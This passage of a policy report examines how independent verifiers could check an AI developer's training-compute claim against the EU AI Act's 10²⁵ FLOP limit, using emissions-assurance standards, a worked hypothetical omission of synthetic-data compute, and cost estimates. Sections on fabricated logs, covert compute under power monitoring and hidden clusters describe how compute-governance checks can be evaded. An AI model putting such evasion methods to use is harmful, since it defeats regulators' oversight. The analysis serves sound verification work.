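| Choice of method | The authority approves a monitoring plan in advance | The developer chooses |
| Tolerance for error | Materiality of 2% or 5% | 30%, in the developer's best judgement |
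| Who files a figure | Every operator | Only developers that reach the limit or expect to |
| Period | One year | The model's whole life |
| Outside check | Reasonable assurance from an accredited verifier | None required |

Much of the method for counting compute is settled enough to verify a claim against. The limit is a single number, every operation counts equally, and the two formulas are simple arithmetic once the inputs are known. A verifier could easily tell whether a developer had left out a merged model, used the wrong number of tokens or counted only the synthetic samples it kept.

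ISAE 3410 requires criteria to cover four things (boundary, gases, methods and disclosure), which can be used to find gaps in the criteria for compute. The equivalent of the gases is clear, since every operation counts the same. The boundary is clear in the listed cases, but in other cases it depends on whether the computation "contributed" to the model's capabilities. For example, the lists don't mention training runs that crash and restart from an earlier saved copy, and two careful developers could disagree about them. The guidelines accept any method that meets the 30% rule. They call for developers to document their assumptions, but a developer below the limit does not have to publish that documentation, or send it to the Commission unless asked.

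The emissions rules also leave room for judgement, for example when a cement maker estimates the size of its coal pile. But the cement maker settles many of these choices before the year begins, in a monitoring plan the authority has agreed to. An AI developer could make similar choices after seeing its total compute. Technical standards might eventually close some of these gaps, but the Commission had not requested any for general-purpose models by October 2026, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025).

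The period a compute claim covers is also unsettled. The AI Act's preamble describes training compute as covering work done before deployment, but under the guidelines a developer's later improvements count as part of the same model, and the developer should monitor the total for as long as the model exists. On the second reading, a claim of 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP that was correct at release becomes wrong if the developer later uses 1.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP for further training. An emissions total for 2026 cannot change in this way once the year is over. A verifier would therefore have to specify the model version and date that its opinion on a compute claim covers.

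## Checking one compute claim at both levels

The two engagements below are hypothetical, because neither the EU nor the US states with compute thresholds require assurance on a compute claim. They apply the emissions standards ISAE 3410 and ISO 14064-3 to an invented developer and use the European Commission's guidelines as the criteria.

The developer has just released a dense language model with 90 billion parameters, which it trained on 15 trillion tokens. It claims training compute of 8.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP, below the EU limit of 10²⁵. The figure is an architecture-based estimate:

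6 × (9 × 10¹⁰) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 8.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP

The developer also has hardware records for the training run. It used 8,192 H100 chips for 30 days, or 2,592,000 seconds, at 40% of their peak speed of 989 trillion FLOP per second:

8,192 × 2,592,000 × (9.89 × 10¹⁴) × 0.4 ≈ 8.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP

The claimed compute is 1.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP below the threshold for the EU's extra duties. The verifier treats an omission of that size as material because it would bring the developer under those duties.

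### The limited assurance engagement

In an interview, the head of the training team tells the verifier how the company counted the tokens and who keeps the hardware records. The verifier then recalculates both estimates, finds no arithmetic mistakes, and compares the results. The hardware-based estimate is about 4% higher.

Erben and colleagues suggest that regulators check compute claims with the same comparison. They note that the two methods can differ by up to a factor of two, and they treat a gap as implausible only if it exceeds a factor of ten. That test is far too loose for this claim, because the hardware-based estimate could reach 8.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, eight times the legal limit, and still pass.

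A verifier who needs to detect an error of 1.9 × 10²⁴ would set a much narrower tolerance, but a 4% gap would still fall within it. The gap also has an ordinary explanation. Training a model of this size on 15 trillion tokens in 30 days requires 38.6% utilisation, and repeating calculations to save memory may account for the remaining 1.4 percentage points.

The verifier has found nothing to suggest a material error, so it gives a clean limited conclusion.

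The claim is nevertheless wrong. Before the training run, the developer had used a 400-billion-parameter model to write training text. That model generated 2.5 trillion tokens, of which the developer kept the best 0.5 trillion and discarded the rest. The 15 trillion training tokens include the 0.5 trillion it kept. The developer never published the generated text, so under the guidelines it must count the computation behind all 2.5 trillion tokens. Generating text takes about two operations per parameter for each token, because the model's parameters stay fixed:

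2 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (2.5 × 10¹²) = 2.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP

8.1 × 10²⁴ + 2.0 × 10²⁴ = 1.01 × 10²⁵ FLOP

The total is over the EU limit. The developer left out a whole category of compute that it should have counted under the guidelines. The omission is 25% of the reported figure, which is less than the guidelines' 30% margin, but that margin is for imprecise estimates.

### Why the two estimates agreed

Both estimates describe the same 30-day run, and neither formula has a term for work that the developer did before the run began.

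If the developer had generated 25 trillion tokens instead of 2.5 trillion, the omitted compute would be 2.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP, twice the legal limit. The two estimates would still be 8.1 × 10²⁴ and 8.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so the verifier would see the same 4% gap.

Comparing the two estimates can reveal errors within the run. If the developer had trained on 20 trillion tokens and reported 15 trillion, the chips would have worked for longer or at higher utilisation, and the hardware-based estimate would be about 1.1 × 10²⁵. That is 38% above the claim, which should prompt questions. Agreement between the estimates is therefore evidence that the claim is accurate. To check that it is complete, the verifier also needs evidence of what the developer did outside the run.

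A published figure can be accurate for one training run and still leave out much of the work behind a model. The Chinese developer DeepSeek reported direct development costs of less than $6 million for its V3 model. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) points out that this figure excluded the cost of training R1, a more powerful model that DeepSeek used to improve V3. The EU guidelines would also exclude R1's training, so whether the omission is an error depends on the criteria used.

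### When a truthful answer would have been enough

The limited assurance verifier could have found the omission by asking a different question. In the table, everyone at the company answers truthfully.

| Question | Truthful answer | Does it point to the omission? |
|---|---|---|
| How many tokens did you train the model on? | 15 trillion | No |
| Does your figure include all the training? | Yes, the whole run | No |
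| Where did the 15 trillion tokens come from? | Web pages, code, licensed text and some text we generated | Yes |
| Did you generate any text for this model, including text you discarded? | Yes, 2.5 trillion tokens | Yes, and it gives the amount |

The second answer is wrong under the guidelines, but the head of training could give it in good faith. The guidelines define training compute in two ways. For a model without systemic risk, it is only the computation that directly contributes to adjusting the parameters. The developer must use a broader cumulative count to find out whether a model reaches the systemic risk limit, and that count includes generating private training data. Someone who had read only the first definition would leave out the data generation.

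Erben and colleagues would treat data generation as separate from training. They argue that it is closer to creating a dataset than to training a model, partly because a developer can store the data and reuse it for other models. They also find it hard to attribute computation to each example when a developer keeps one answer in ten for one dataset and one in a hundred for another.

The answers also depend on whom the verifier asks. The training team may receive a finished dataset from colleagues and know little about how they made it. The person who ran the text generation could answer the last question in the table from memory.

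Once someone mentions generated text, the limited assurance verifier has a sign of a possible material omission and must investigate. The verifier needs only the size of the generating model and the number of tokens to calculate that the total is over the limit. Limited assurance can therefore catch this error if the company is honest and the verifier asks about each item on the Commission's list of what counts.

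A written account could make an auditor less likely to overlook generated data. Casper and colleagues want developers to produce an itemised report that an auditor can check, with reasons for every estimate and exclusion. Unlike a single total, a report with a line for generated data would force the invented developer to enter 2.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP, justify leaving it out or make a false statement.

### The reasonable assurance engagement

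The reasonable assurance verifier needs evidence that nothing is missing, so it starts by tracing the 15 trillion training tokens to their sources.

| Source | Tokens (trillions) | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 11.5 | Download logs |
| Computer code | 1.8 | Download logs and licences |
| Books and journals | 1.2 | Contracts and invoices |
| "Augmented text" | 0.5 | No outside source |

The last row leads the verifier to the text generation, but the dataset contains only the text the developer kept. Counting the computation for those 0.5 trillion tokens would add 4 × 10²³ FLOP and bring the total to 8.5 × 10²⁴, still under the limit. Including the computation for the 2 trillion discarded tokens would take the total over the limit, but the verifier cannot find those tokens in the training data.

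Developers do discard generated text. *Thomson* (2026), a report on models for legal, tax and journalism work, describes how several models each answered the same query for part of the training data. A judging model ranked the answers, and only the best one and a weaker one for contrast entered the training set. Counting the answers in that set would not show how many the models had written.

To find the discarded text, the verifier first asks for a record of every hour of chip time the developer used in the six months before release. It then matches those hours to the job log, which lists what each chip was doing.

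| Use | Chip-hours (millions) |
|---|---|
| Main training run | 5.9 |
| Generating training text | 2.8 |
| Answering customers | 2.0 |
| Experiments and tests | 1.3 |
| Total | 12.0 |

The figure for generated text assumes 20% utilisation. The developer's claim and the hardware records that the limited assurance verifier saw covered only the first row.

The verifier can also work out how many unexplained chip-hours it can tolerate. At 40% utilisation, a million chip-hours amount to about 1.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so roughly 1.3 million would push the original claim over the limit. The experiments and tests add up to about that many, so the verifier examines a sample of those jobs to see whether any trained this model or produced data for it.

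This reconciliation depends on the job log, so the verifier tests the controls over the log. The verifier checks who can start a job without a label, who can edit or delete an entry, and whether an edit leaves a trace. It then picks jobs from the system that assigns work to the chips and looks for them in the log. If an administrator could delete a job from the log without leaving a trace, the verifier would need to rely more on evidence from outside the company.

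### What the cloud provider can confirm

The developer rents its chips, so the verifier asks the cloud provider how many hours it billed. The provider confirms 12.0 million. If someone had removed the hours spent on text generation from the log, leaving only 9.2 million, the verifier would have found the gap by comparing the two totals.

Erben and colleagues explain that cloud records give only an upper bound on the size of a training run, because some of the computing capacity may have gone to other work. A regulator can estimate this bound by multiplying the chips' peak speed by the hours available and an assumed utilisation, or more precisely by using data on how busy the chips and their connections were.

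At full speed, 12.0 million chip-hours could deliver 4.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so the bound is too high to settle this developer's claim. It would be more useful for a small developer, because one that rented fewer than 2.8 million H100-hours in total could not have reached 10²⁵ FLOP on those chips at the same peak speed. If the small developer trained with 8-bit numbers, which about double the peak speed, the threshold falls to 1.4 million hours.

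Cloud providers already collect most of the data. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates billing records as usable now because they include chip types, chip-hours and network use. However, each provider has records only for its own services. A developer that trained with one company and generated text with another could show the verifier complete records from the first and leave out the second.

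A regulator would also face a legal problem, because about 75% of data centres are outside Europe. Erben and colleagues suggest that developers could volunteer the records as proof of compliance. An assurance engagement suits this approach because the client can authorise its cloud provider to answer the verifier directly. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* discusses a stricter system, in which developers would notify an authority before training a highly capable model and cloud providers would check the notification before granting access to the chips.

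### The independent estimate

Finally, the verifier makes its own estimate. It counts the parameters in the saved model and takes the number of tokens from the system that fed data to the chips. It also reruns a short part of the run to measure the training speed. To finish in 30 days, the full cluster must have processed about 5.8 million tokens per second.

The verifier has to find out whether the model that generated the text is dense or a mixture of experts. If it were a mixture of experts that used only 40 billion of its 400 billion parameters for each token, the omitted computation would be 2.0 × 10²³ FLOP and the total would be 8.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, under the limit. The configuration file confirms that the model is dense.

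A total of 1.01 × 10²⁵ is only 1% over the limit, and the estimate could easily be wrong by more than that. Correcting some of the likely errors would raise the total. It is 1.04 × 10²⁵ with the hardware-based estimate of the main run, and the model that generated the text used further computation to process its instructions. Even so, the verifier might hesitate to state that the true total exceeds 10²⁵.

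The verifier can reject the claim without settling that question. The developer reported 8.1 × 10²⁴ and left out 2.0 × 10²⁴, which is more than the material amount, so the verifier asks for a correction. If the developer accepts it, the corrected figure is over the limit and the developer has to notify the Commission. If the developer refuses, the verifier gives an adverse opinion, because the error affects the only figure in the claim.

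### Electricity as another source of evidence

Erben and colleagues suggest comparing the other two estimates with a third, based on energy use. Developers that must keep technical documentation under the AI Act have to include the model's known or estimated energy consumption, which a regulator could use to work out how many hours the chips ran.

The scope of the energy figure matters as much as its accuracy. If each chip draws 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and other equipment, the main run used about 8.3 million kilowatt-hours, out of 16.8 million for all the developer's work over the six months. A verifier who asks only about the main run gets a third estimate that agrees with the other two and, like them, leaves out the developer's other work. With the larger figure, the verifier would have to ask what the other chips were doing.

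A dishonest operator could also do more computation than its electricity use suggests, because the energy needed for one operation depends on the number format, the data and the chip's voltage, all of which the operator controls. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) measured these effects on A100 chips in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* They calculated how much hidden computation a power reading could not rule out, as a share of what the machine could do at full speed in the declared number format. The share was 116% in the worst case, exceeding 100% because hidden work can use a faster format. An operator deliberately trying to match the expected energy use could hide at least 41%.

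The 8,192 chips in the example could have performed 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 30 days at full speed. If the A100 results applied to them, an operator could hide at least 8.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, more than the whole declared run. Kimpson and colleagues reduced the share of computation that could be hidden to 5.9% by adding strict conditions, such as letting the verifier rerun the declared work. Here, that share would be about 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is less than the 1.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP between the claim and the limit. Power readings could therefore support this claim only alongside other checks.

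### Declared and undeclared computation

The omitted text generation was an undeclared use of chips that the verifier could have known about. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) treats such use as a separate problem from checking what a developer has declared. Its framework is for agreements between countries on AI work that uses thousands of chips, but it also fits a single developer's claim. It divides verification into four tasks.

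| Task | In the example | Limited assurance | Reasonable assurance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirm that declared work happened as described | The 30-day run | Recalculation and comparison | Source records and an independent estimate |
| Confirm that declared work follows the rules | Whether the total is under 10²⁵ FLOP | Judged on the main run alone | Judged on everything found |
| Find undeclared uses of known chips | The text generation | Questions to staff | Reconciliation of all chip-hours |
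| Find undeclared chips | A second cluster, if one exists | Questions to staff | Questions, payments and outside records |

Baker and colleagues argue that a system's chance of catching a violation is roughly its chance of succeeding at the weakest of these tasks, because a cheater will choose the easiest way. The limited assurance verifier could have spent another month narrowing the 4% gap to 1% without getting any closer to finding the missing 2.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

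A developer could also split an omission between tasks. It might mislabel 1.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP of work on its known chips and do another 1.0 × 10²⁴ on chips the verifier doesn't know about. Each part is below the material amount, but together they exceed it. Baker and colleagues suggest lower thresholds for the separate tasks, such as half the overall threshold. Emissions verifiers similarly work to a performance materiality below the main threshold.

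Some technical methods for finding undeclared work would miss this omission. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, use a power meter outside the operator's control to look for the regular rise and fall in power that training causes about once a second. In simulations, their method detected at least 96% of training runs when the operator made no attempt to hide them, with a false alarm rate of 1%. Against the best evasion they found, it still detected at least 87% of runs over a day. But generating text is the same kind of work as answering customers, and it lacks that regular pattern. The meter could confirm when the main run took place but miss the 2.8 million chip-hours the developer used to write training data.

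### Fabricated logs

Reasonable assurance works less well if the developer falsifies its records. The developer in this example could relabel its 2.8 million hours of text generation as answering customers, and the cloud provider would still confirm the total of 12.0 million hours. A verifier could compare the log with customers' bills, which would support only 2.0 million of the 4.8 million hours logged as answering customers. That check would fail if the developer also offered a free service and inflated its usage figures.

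Erben and colleagues warn that comparing estimates would not detect fraudulent reporting. The regulator would be checking the developer's numbers against one another, and a developer that invents one can adjust the rest to match. They conclude that direct verification would require the regulator, or a third party it trusts, to have access to the hardware.

Proof-of-learning is meant to make training records harder to fake. A developer saves copies of the model during training, along with the data used between them. A verifier then reruns some of the intervals and checks that each ends at the next saved copy. *OVIG* (2026) adds a safeguard: the developer must commit to its record before anyone chooses which intervals to rerun, so it cannot prepare only those. However, *SciCheck* (2026) notes that other researchers have built false logs that pass a proof-of-learning check, using fewer resources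 than honest training.

Even a perfect rerun would show only that the developer did the work it declared. That gives a minimum for training compute, but a claim to be under a limit needs a maximum. The hypothetical developer could let the verifier rerun all 30 days of training and pass, because the main run happened as described.

Cryptographic proofs have the same weakness for this purpose, and they can also require a lot of computation. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) says that proving the full training process for large language models takes too much computation to be practical. It instead proves how well a finished model performs on text that an auditor chooses. The computation needed for this proof does not depend on how long the training took, which makes the proof practical but prevents it from showing how much computation the developer used.

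Digital signatures address a narrower problem. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (2026) proposes signed records of a run's data, code, chip type, and start and end times. *AIBoMGen* (2026) describes a platform that produces such a record itself as it trains a model, so that a verifier can detect later changes. The prototype handles fairly simple tasks with tables and images, which are far smaller than a 30-day run on thousands of chips.

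A signature protects a record only after someone signs it. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026), which proposes a tamper-evident training ledger, acknowledges that checking the ledger does not independently verify that the training ran correctly. Checking for tampering also can't reveal a job that the developer never entered.

### Developers that own their data centres

The cloud provider's confirmation was the strongest outside evidence in the example. A developer that owns its data centre has no such provider. If a developer and its provider belong to the same corporate group, the confirmation does not come from an independent party. Erben and colleagues raise this concern about closely integrated companies.

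The reconciliation is also harder if the developer owns its chips. A developer that rents chips pays by the hour, so the verifier can compare the recorded hours with the bill. If this developer owned its 8,192 chips, they would provide about 36 million chip-hours over six months. The verifier would have to account for the 12.0 million hours of recorded work and also check that the chips were idle for the other 24 million. Purchase invoices and a count at the site could confirm the number of chips. Electricity bills would help confirm the idle time, because idle chips draw less power, but a bill for the whole site might also cover offices and other computers.

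Outside monitoring could eventually replace some of this evidence. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device that would record a fingerprint of all data entering and leaving a data centre. The operator would later have to show that its declared work accounted for that traffic. The device is still a schematic design. It would also have to be in place before training began, so an assurance verifier who arrives after the model's release could not use it.

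### Hidden clusters

None of these checks works on chips that the verifier doesn't know exist. The verifier can search the developer's accounts for payments to other cloud providers and chip sellers, and ask managers to confirm in writing that they have disclosed everything, but it may still miss a cluster that a partner or an affiliate paid for.

Text generation is especially easy to move elsewhere because separate groups of chips can generate different parts of the text without communicating. The 2.8 million chip-hours in the example equal about 1,000 chips running for four months. The developer could then bring in the finished text as an ordinary dataset.

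*Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026) studies whether electricity records could reveal small training sites with between 16 and 2,048 chips. Even the smallest site draws about 20 times as much power as a typical household, so inspectors can rule out residential meters. For commercial and industrial meters, the records can limit how many sites inspectors would have to visit. A 16-chip site would need 20 years to generate the omitted text, while a 2,048-chip site would need less than two months, so the larger sites matter most for a claim like this one.

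A private verifier has no access to national electricity records and no right to enter other companies' buildings. Employees may be the best source of information about a hidden cluster. Baker and colleagues think whistleblower programmes are simple enough to set up now, but they are unsure how well these would work, because that depends on how many people know about the cluster and how loyal they are. EU whistleblower protections already cover reports of AI Act violations.

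Ansari describes a proposed level of AI auditing meant to detect active deception through short-notice inspections, continuous monitoring and destructive tests on hardware samples. The researchers who proposed it say it is not yet technically or organisationally feasible.

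## What each level costs

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates companies that sell shares to the public, estimated in 2022 and 2024 what each level of assurance would cost under a new climate rule. The rule would make large listed companies publish their Scope 1 and 2 emissions, if material to investors, and pay a verifier to check them.

The rule has never taken effect, so no company has paid for assurance under it and the cost figures are forecasts. The commissioners adopted it by three votes to two in March 2024, suspended it the next month while courts considered challenges, and stopped defending it a year later (SEC, *Rescission of Climate-Related Disclosure Rules*, 2026). In 2026 they proposed to withdraw it. Public pension managers objected (Chemnick, *Public pension managers urge SEC against scrapping climate disclosures*, 2026).

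### Prices for both levels

The SEC's proposed rule, *The Enhancement and Standardization of Climate-Related Disclosures for Investors* (2022), gave the first estimates. The SEC's staff started from companies' financial audit fees. In 2020 the median audit fee was about $990,000 for mid-sized listed companies ("accelerated filers") and $2.8 million for large ones ("large accelerated filers"). An academic study suggested that assurance on a sustainability report might cost 5% to 10% of that fee.

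The staff then adjusted for three factors: emissions are only part of a sustainability report, a verifier may charge more when its statement goes into an official filing, and reasonable assurance costs more than limited assurance.

For the final rule in 2024, the SEC could also draw on estimates that companies had submitted. In 2026 the SEC raised its 2024 figures of $50,000 and $150,000 by 5.37% for inflation, to $52,685 and $158,055.

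| Estimate | Companies | Limited assurance, per year | Reasonable assurance, per year | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 proposal | Mid-sized | $45,000 ($30,000 to $60,000) | $75,000 ($50,000 to $100,000) | 1.7 |
| 2022 proposal | Large | $110,000 ($75,000 to $145,000) | $175,000 ($115,000 to $235,000) | 1.6 |
| 2024 final rule, in 2025 prices | No split by size | $52,685 | $158,055 | 3.0 |

(The text beside the 2026 table gives $56,916 for limited assurance, but in the table that amount belongs to the disclosure of climate targets.)

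The ratios from 2022 are weak evidence of what the market charges. The staff used an average price difference between the levels as an input to the calculation, so the resulting ratio of about 1.6 mostly reflects that input.

The final rule's table gives one price for each level, whatever the size of the company. If the companies behind the reasonable assurance figure were larger than those behind the limited one, some of the threefold gap comes from their size. Neither estimate uses the best evidence, which would be quotes for both levels from the same verifier for the same company. These numbers suggest only that reasonable assurance costs roughly 1.6 to 3 times as much as limited assurance.

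CARB's *California Corporate Greenhouse Gas Reporting Regulation* (2026), the state's analysis of what SB 253 will cost, puts limited assurance at $55,213 a year for companies with more than $1 billion in revenue. CARB took this figure from the SEC's final rule and converted it to 2025 prices, so it doesn't independently confirm the SEC's estimate. CARB also reports that the estimate is based on 18 individual companies and an industry survey of 39 more, which is a small sample but a better basis than a percentage of audit fees.

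CARB expects 2,551 companies to report and assumes each will pay full price for assurance, although about 40% already buy some. On that basis, assurance would cost $141 million a year, a little over a third of the regulation's total direct cost. The total for 2030 still uses the price of limited assurance, even though California expects to require reasonable assurance on Scope 1 and 2 emissions from that year (Ramboll, *Regulatory roundup CARB July 2026 update*, 2026). If reasonable assurance costs three times as much, the assurance bill would rise to about $423 million a year.

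### Why reasonable assurance costs more

Most of a verifier's fee pays for people's time. Some of that time is the same at either level, because the verifier has to learn how the company works, check the criteria and write a report. Reasonable assurance takes extra days, mainly for testing controls, checking entries against their sources and visiting more sites.

How much the price rises therefore depends on the company. The day counts below, which are invented, compare the glassworks from the earlier sections with a company that runs ten plants.

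| Days of work | Glassworks, limited | Glassworks, reasonable | Ten plants, limited | Ten plants, reasonable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning, learning the business, reporting | 8 | 8 | 12 | 12 |
| Checks on data and controls | 3 | 10 | 6 | 28 |
| Time on site | 1 | 2 | 2 | 20 |
| Total | 12 | 20 | 20 | 60 |

Reasonable assurance costs 1.7 times as much as limited assurance for the glassworks and 3.0 times as much for the company with ten plants. A limited assurance verifier can visit two of the ten plants, while a reasonable assurance verifier may have to visit them all. The difference is smaller for the glassworks because it has only one plant, so a limited assurance verifier can skip little of the work.

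Specialist fees widen the cost gap between limited and reasonable assurance. For example, a verifier who takes coal samples instead of reading the company's own laboratory results has to pay a chemist to analyze them.

Liability may also widen the price gap between limited and reasonable assurance. Reasonable assurance gives a positive opinion, which is easier to prove wrong, so a verifier may charge more to cover the risk of a lawsuit. Companies and others who commented on the SEC's rule warned that more exposure to lawsuits could raise both audit fees and insurance premiums.

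Assurance usually costs more in the first year than in later ones. CARB cites an EU estimate that the cost falls by about 30% after the first year. A company that pays $150,000 at first would then pay about $105,000. CARB left this saving out of its own calculation to avoid understating the cost.

Forecasts of assurance prices differ. Commenters told the SEC that a legal requirement would let verifiers charge more, at least for a while, because too few were qualified. CARB expects prices to fall as more firms enter the business. Both could be right, since prices could rise in the first years and fall later.

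### The cost of having something to verify

A company also has to produce the figures and keep records that a verifier can follow. The official analyses price this work separately from the verifier's fee.

| Cost of measuring and reporting Scope 1 and 2 emissions | First year | Each later year |
|---|---|---|
| SEC, 2025 prices | $159,492 | $70,176 |
| CARB, 2025 prices | $141,431 | $73,544 |

By the SEC's figures, a company's records in a later year cost more than limited assurance but less than half as much as reasonable assurance. Records and the assurance fee together cost about $123,000 a year with limited assurance and $228,000 with reasonable assurance. The total is therefore 1.9 times as high with reasonable assurance, while the fee alone is 3 times as high.

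That comparison probably understates the cost of reasonable assurance, because it assumes that the same records are enough for both levels. For reasonable assurance, the glassworks would have to find its calibration records, show that someone compared the meter with the invoices each month, and make staff available to the verifier. This might add little cost for a company with well-kept records, but one with poor records could spend more on preparation than on the verifier.

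Estimates for the recording work itself vary widely. One software company told the SEC in 2022 that the first year of counting Scope 1 and 2 emissions costs $45,000 for a company starting from nothing and $25,000 for one that already has data and policies. A large energy company said its climate report, which covered much more than emissions, took 40 employees, 20 of them nearly full time for six months.

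Surveys do not narrow the range of costs much. CARB describes a 2026 survey of 30 mid-sized and large companies by the Society for Corporate Governance. Of those companies, 41% spent at least $250,000 on reporting and 7% spent less than $50,000. CARB suspects the survey over-represents larger companies.

CARB cites a European estimate from the European Financial Reporting Advisory Group (EFRAG), which drafts the EU's reporting standards. EFRAG surveyed 89 organisations and estimated that the largest companies would spend about $370,000 a year on the whole CSRD, of which only about $31,000 was for reporting emissions of all three scopes. CARB's own estimate for the same three scopes is about $138,000, more than four times as high, partly because CARB chose the top of each range it had.

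A company that must publish its emissions has to count them whether or not anyone checks the total, so the only part of this spending that is a cost of assurance is the extra work of making the count verifiable.

### An estimate for the compute claim

The same approach can give a rough, illustrative price for checking the claim of 8.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The day counts, day rates and chip prices are all invented, and readers with real quotes can use those instead.

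The tasks are based on the two engagements in the previous section. The limited engagement is slightly more extensive here because it includes questions about every kind of computation on the European Commission's list.

| Task | Limited, days | Reasonable, days |
|---|---|---|
| Plan the work and learn how the developer trains models and counts compute | 6 | 10 |
| Recalculate the two estimates and compare them | 3 | 3 |
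| Question staff about each item on the Commission's list | 5 | 5 |
| Trace the training data to its sources | 0 | 10 |
| Reconcile all chip-hours and examine a sample of jobs | 0 | 16 |
| Test the controls over the job log | 0 | 10 |
| Get the cloud provider's confirmation and look for other suppliers | 0 | 6 |
| Make an independent estimate, including a partial rerun | 0 | 10 |
| Review the evidence and write the report | 6 | 10 |
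| Total | 20 | 80 |

Specialists who can read the logs of a large computing cluster and recognise a suspicious job do 5 of the 20 days of work at the limited level and 50 of the 80 at the reasonable level. Their estimated rate is $4,000 a day, twice the rate for other staff, because developers compete for the same people.

Confidentiality adds to the cost. A job log can reveal unreleased projects, and a list of data sources is a trade secret. The developer would probably refuse to let copies leave its premises, so the verifier would work on the developer's machines, under supervision and a detailed legal agreement. The estimate includes $10,000 for this for limited assurance and $40,000 for reasonable assurance.

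The partial rerun also uses chips. One hour on all 8,192 of them, at $2 per chip-hour, costs about $16,000.

| Item | Limited | Reasonable |
|---|---|---|
| General staff at $2,000 a day | $30,000 | $60,000 |
| Specialists at $4,000 a day | $20,000 | $200,000 |
| Secure access | $10,000 | $40,000 |
| Chips for the rerun | $0 | $16,000 |
| Total | $60,000 | $316,000 |

Reasonable assurance costs 5.3 times as much as limited assurance in this estimate, well above the highest ratio for emissions. Most of the difference comes from the number of days, because the ratio would still be 4.3 if specialists charged the ordinary rate. A limited assurance verifier can do little on a compute claim beyond recalculating two formulas and questioning a few people, whereas reasonable assurance involves checking months of logs. However, the ratio depends on invented day counts, and it would fall if the limited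 assurance verifier chose to look at the cloud bills.

The questions about the Commission's list take five days and cost at most $20,000, even if specialists ask all of them. One of those questions would have uncovered the missing text generation, provided that staff answered honestly.

Secure access could cost more than estimated if it slows the work. Tracing the data, reconciling the chip-hours and testing the log take a total of 36 specialist days. If supervision made each task take 50% longer, the verifier would need 18 more days, and the total cost of reasonable assurance would rise by $72,000 to about $388,000.

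The developer's own preparation adds to the cost. If its engineers, also at $4,000 a day, spend 5 days helping with the limited engagement and 40 with the reasonable one, that comes to $20,000 and $160,000 respectively. A developer that rents its chips already has bills for them and probably a job log, so it may start with better records than many companies reporting emissions for the first time. But it may not have recorded why it ran each job, in which case its engineers would have to reconstruct six months of decisions from memory and old messages.

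A developer could pay less for assurance on later models because the verifier could reuse much of what it had learned about the job log, as long as it confirmed that the controls still worked. The verifier would still have to trace new training data each time, and the developer would have to pay again whenever it trained an existing model further.

### Compared with the training run

The main run took 5.9 million chip-hours, which cost about $11.8 million at $2 per chip-hour. The verifier's fee would be 0.5% of that for limited assurance and 2.7% for reasonable assurance. Adding the developer's preparation costs would bring the totals to 0.7% and 4.0%.

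The table shows how the fee, without preparation, responds to the assumptions. Doubling the days and doubling the day rates have the same effect.

| Assumption | Limited fee | Share of run | Reasonable fee | Share of run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As above | $60,000 | 0.5% | $316,000 | 2.7% |
| Days or day rates double | $110,000 | 0.9% | $576,000 | 4.9% |
| Days and day rates both double | $210,000 | 1.8% | $1,096,000 | 9.3% |
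| Chips cost $4 an hour | $60,000 | 0.3% | $333,000 | 1.4% |
| Chips cost $1 an hour | $60,000 | 1.0% | $308,000 | 5.2% |

Reasonable assurance costs less than a tenth as much as the run in every row, and it comes close to a tenth only with a fourfold error in the cost of labour. We can therefore be fairly confident that the fee is small compared with the cost of the run, even though the individual prices are all uncertain.

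The main run also accounts for only part of the developer's spending. The developer used another 2.8 million chip-hours to generate training text and 1.3 million on experiments and tests. With those included, it spent about $20 million on chips, and the fee for reasonable assurance is 1.6% of that total. Including salaries would lower the percentage further.

Delay could matter more to a developer than the fee. Eighty person-days is about four weeks of work for a team of four, so a developer that had to wait for the opinion before releasing its model would lose a month of sales. It could avoid most of the wait by letting the verifier start on the controls and data sources during the 30-day run, leaving the final reconciliation until afterward.

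### Who pays

The SEC points out that companies may pass the cost of emissions assurance on to customers, workers and shareholders. An AI developer would probably do the same with the cost of checking its compute claim, and few customers would notice if the check cost 0.5% or even 5% as much as one training run.

Letting the developer hire and pay the verifier affects the quality of the work more than the developer's budget. A developer that wants a clean opinion can choose a lenient verifier, or agree a fixed fee that doesn't cover unexpected work. If following up the missing text generation takes ten more specialist days, a verifier on a fixed fee would have to bear the extra $40,000 itself, unlike a verifier in the EU ETS.

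A regulator could instead collect the money and appoint the verifier. California has set a partial precedent. According to Deloitte's *California Climate Legislation Update* (2026), the regulation that CARB adopted in February 2026 for the state's climate disclosure laws provided for implementation fees. Those fees do not pay for verifiers, but a similar charge on AI developers could. The developer would still pay, but it could no longer reward a lenient verifier with next year's contract.

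Competition may lower prices less for AI compute claims than for emissions reports. SB 253 alone will create about 2,500 customers for verifiers every year. Only a few developers train models near the compute thresholds, so a specialised firm might have a handful of clients and little reason to cut its rates. It would also struggle to stay independent of a client that provided much of its income.

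### Small developers

Much of a verifier's work is the same for a small model as for a large one. The verifier has to learn how the developer keeps its records whether the run used a hundred chips or ten thousand. A fixed fee is therefore a greater burden for a small developer, as the table shows for a fee of $316,000. The table assumes the same chips, utilisation and rental price as before.

| Training compute | Chip rental | Reasonable assurance as a share |
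|---|---|---|
| 10²³ FLOP | $140,000 | 225% |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | $1.4 million | 23% |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | $14 million | 2.3% |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | $140 million | 0.2% |

A rule requiring reasonable assurance from every developer of a general-purpose model would be disproportionate for a model trained with 10²³ FLOP, because the check would cost more than twice as much as the training.

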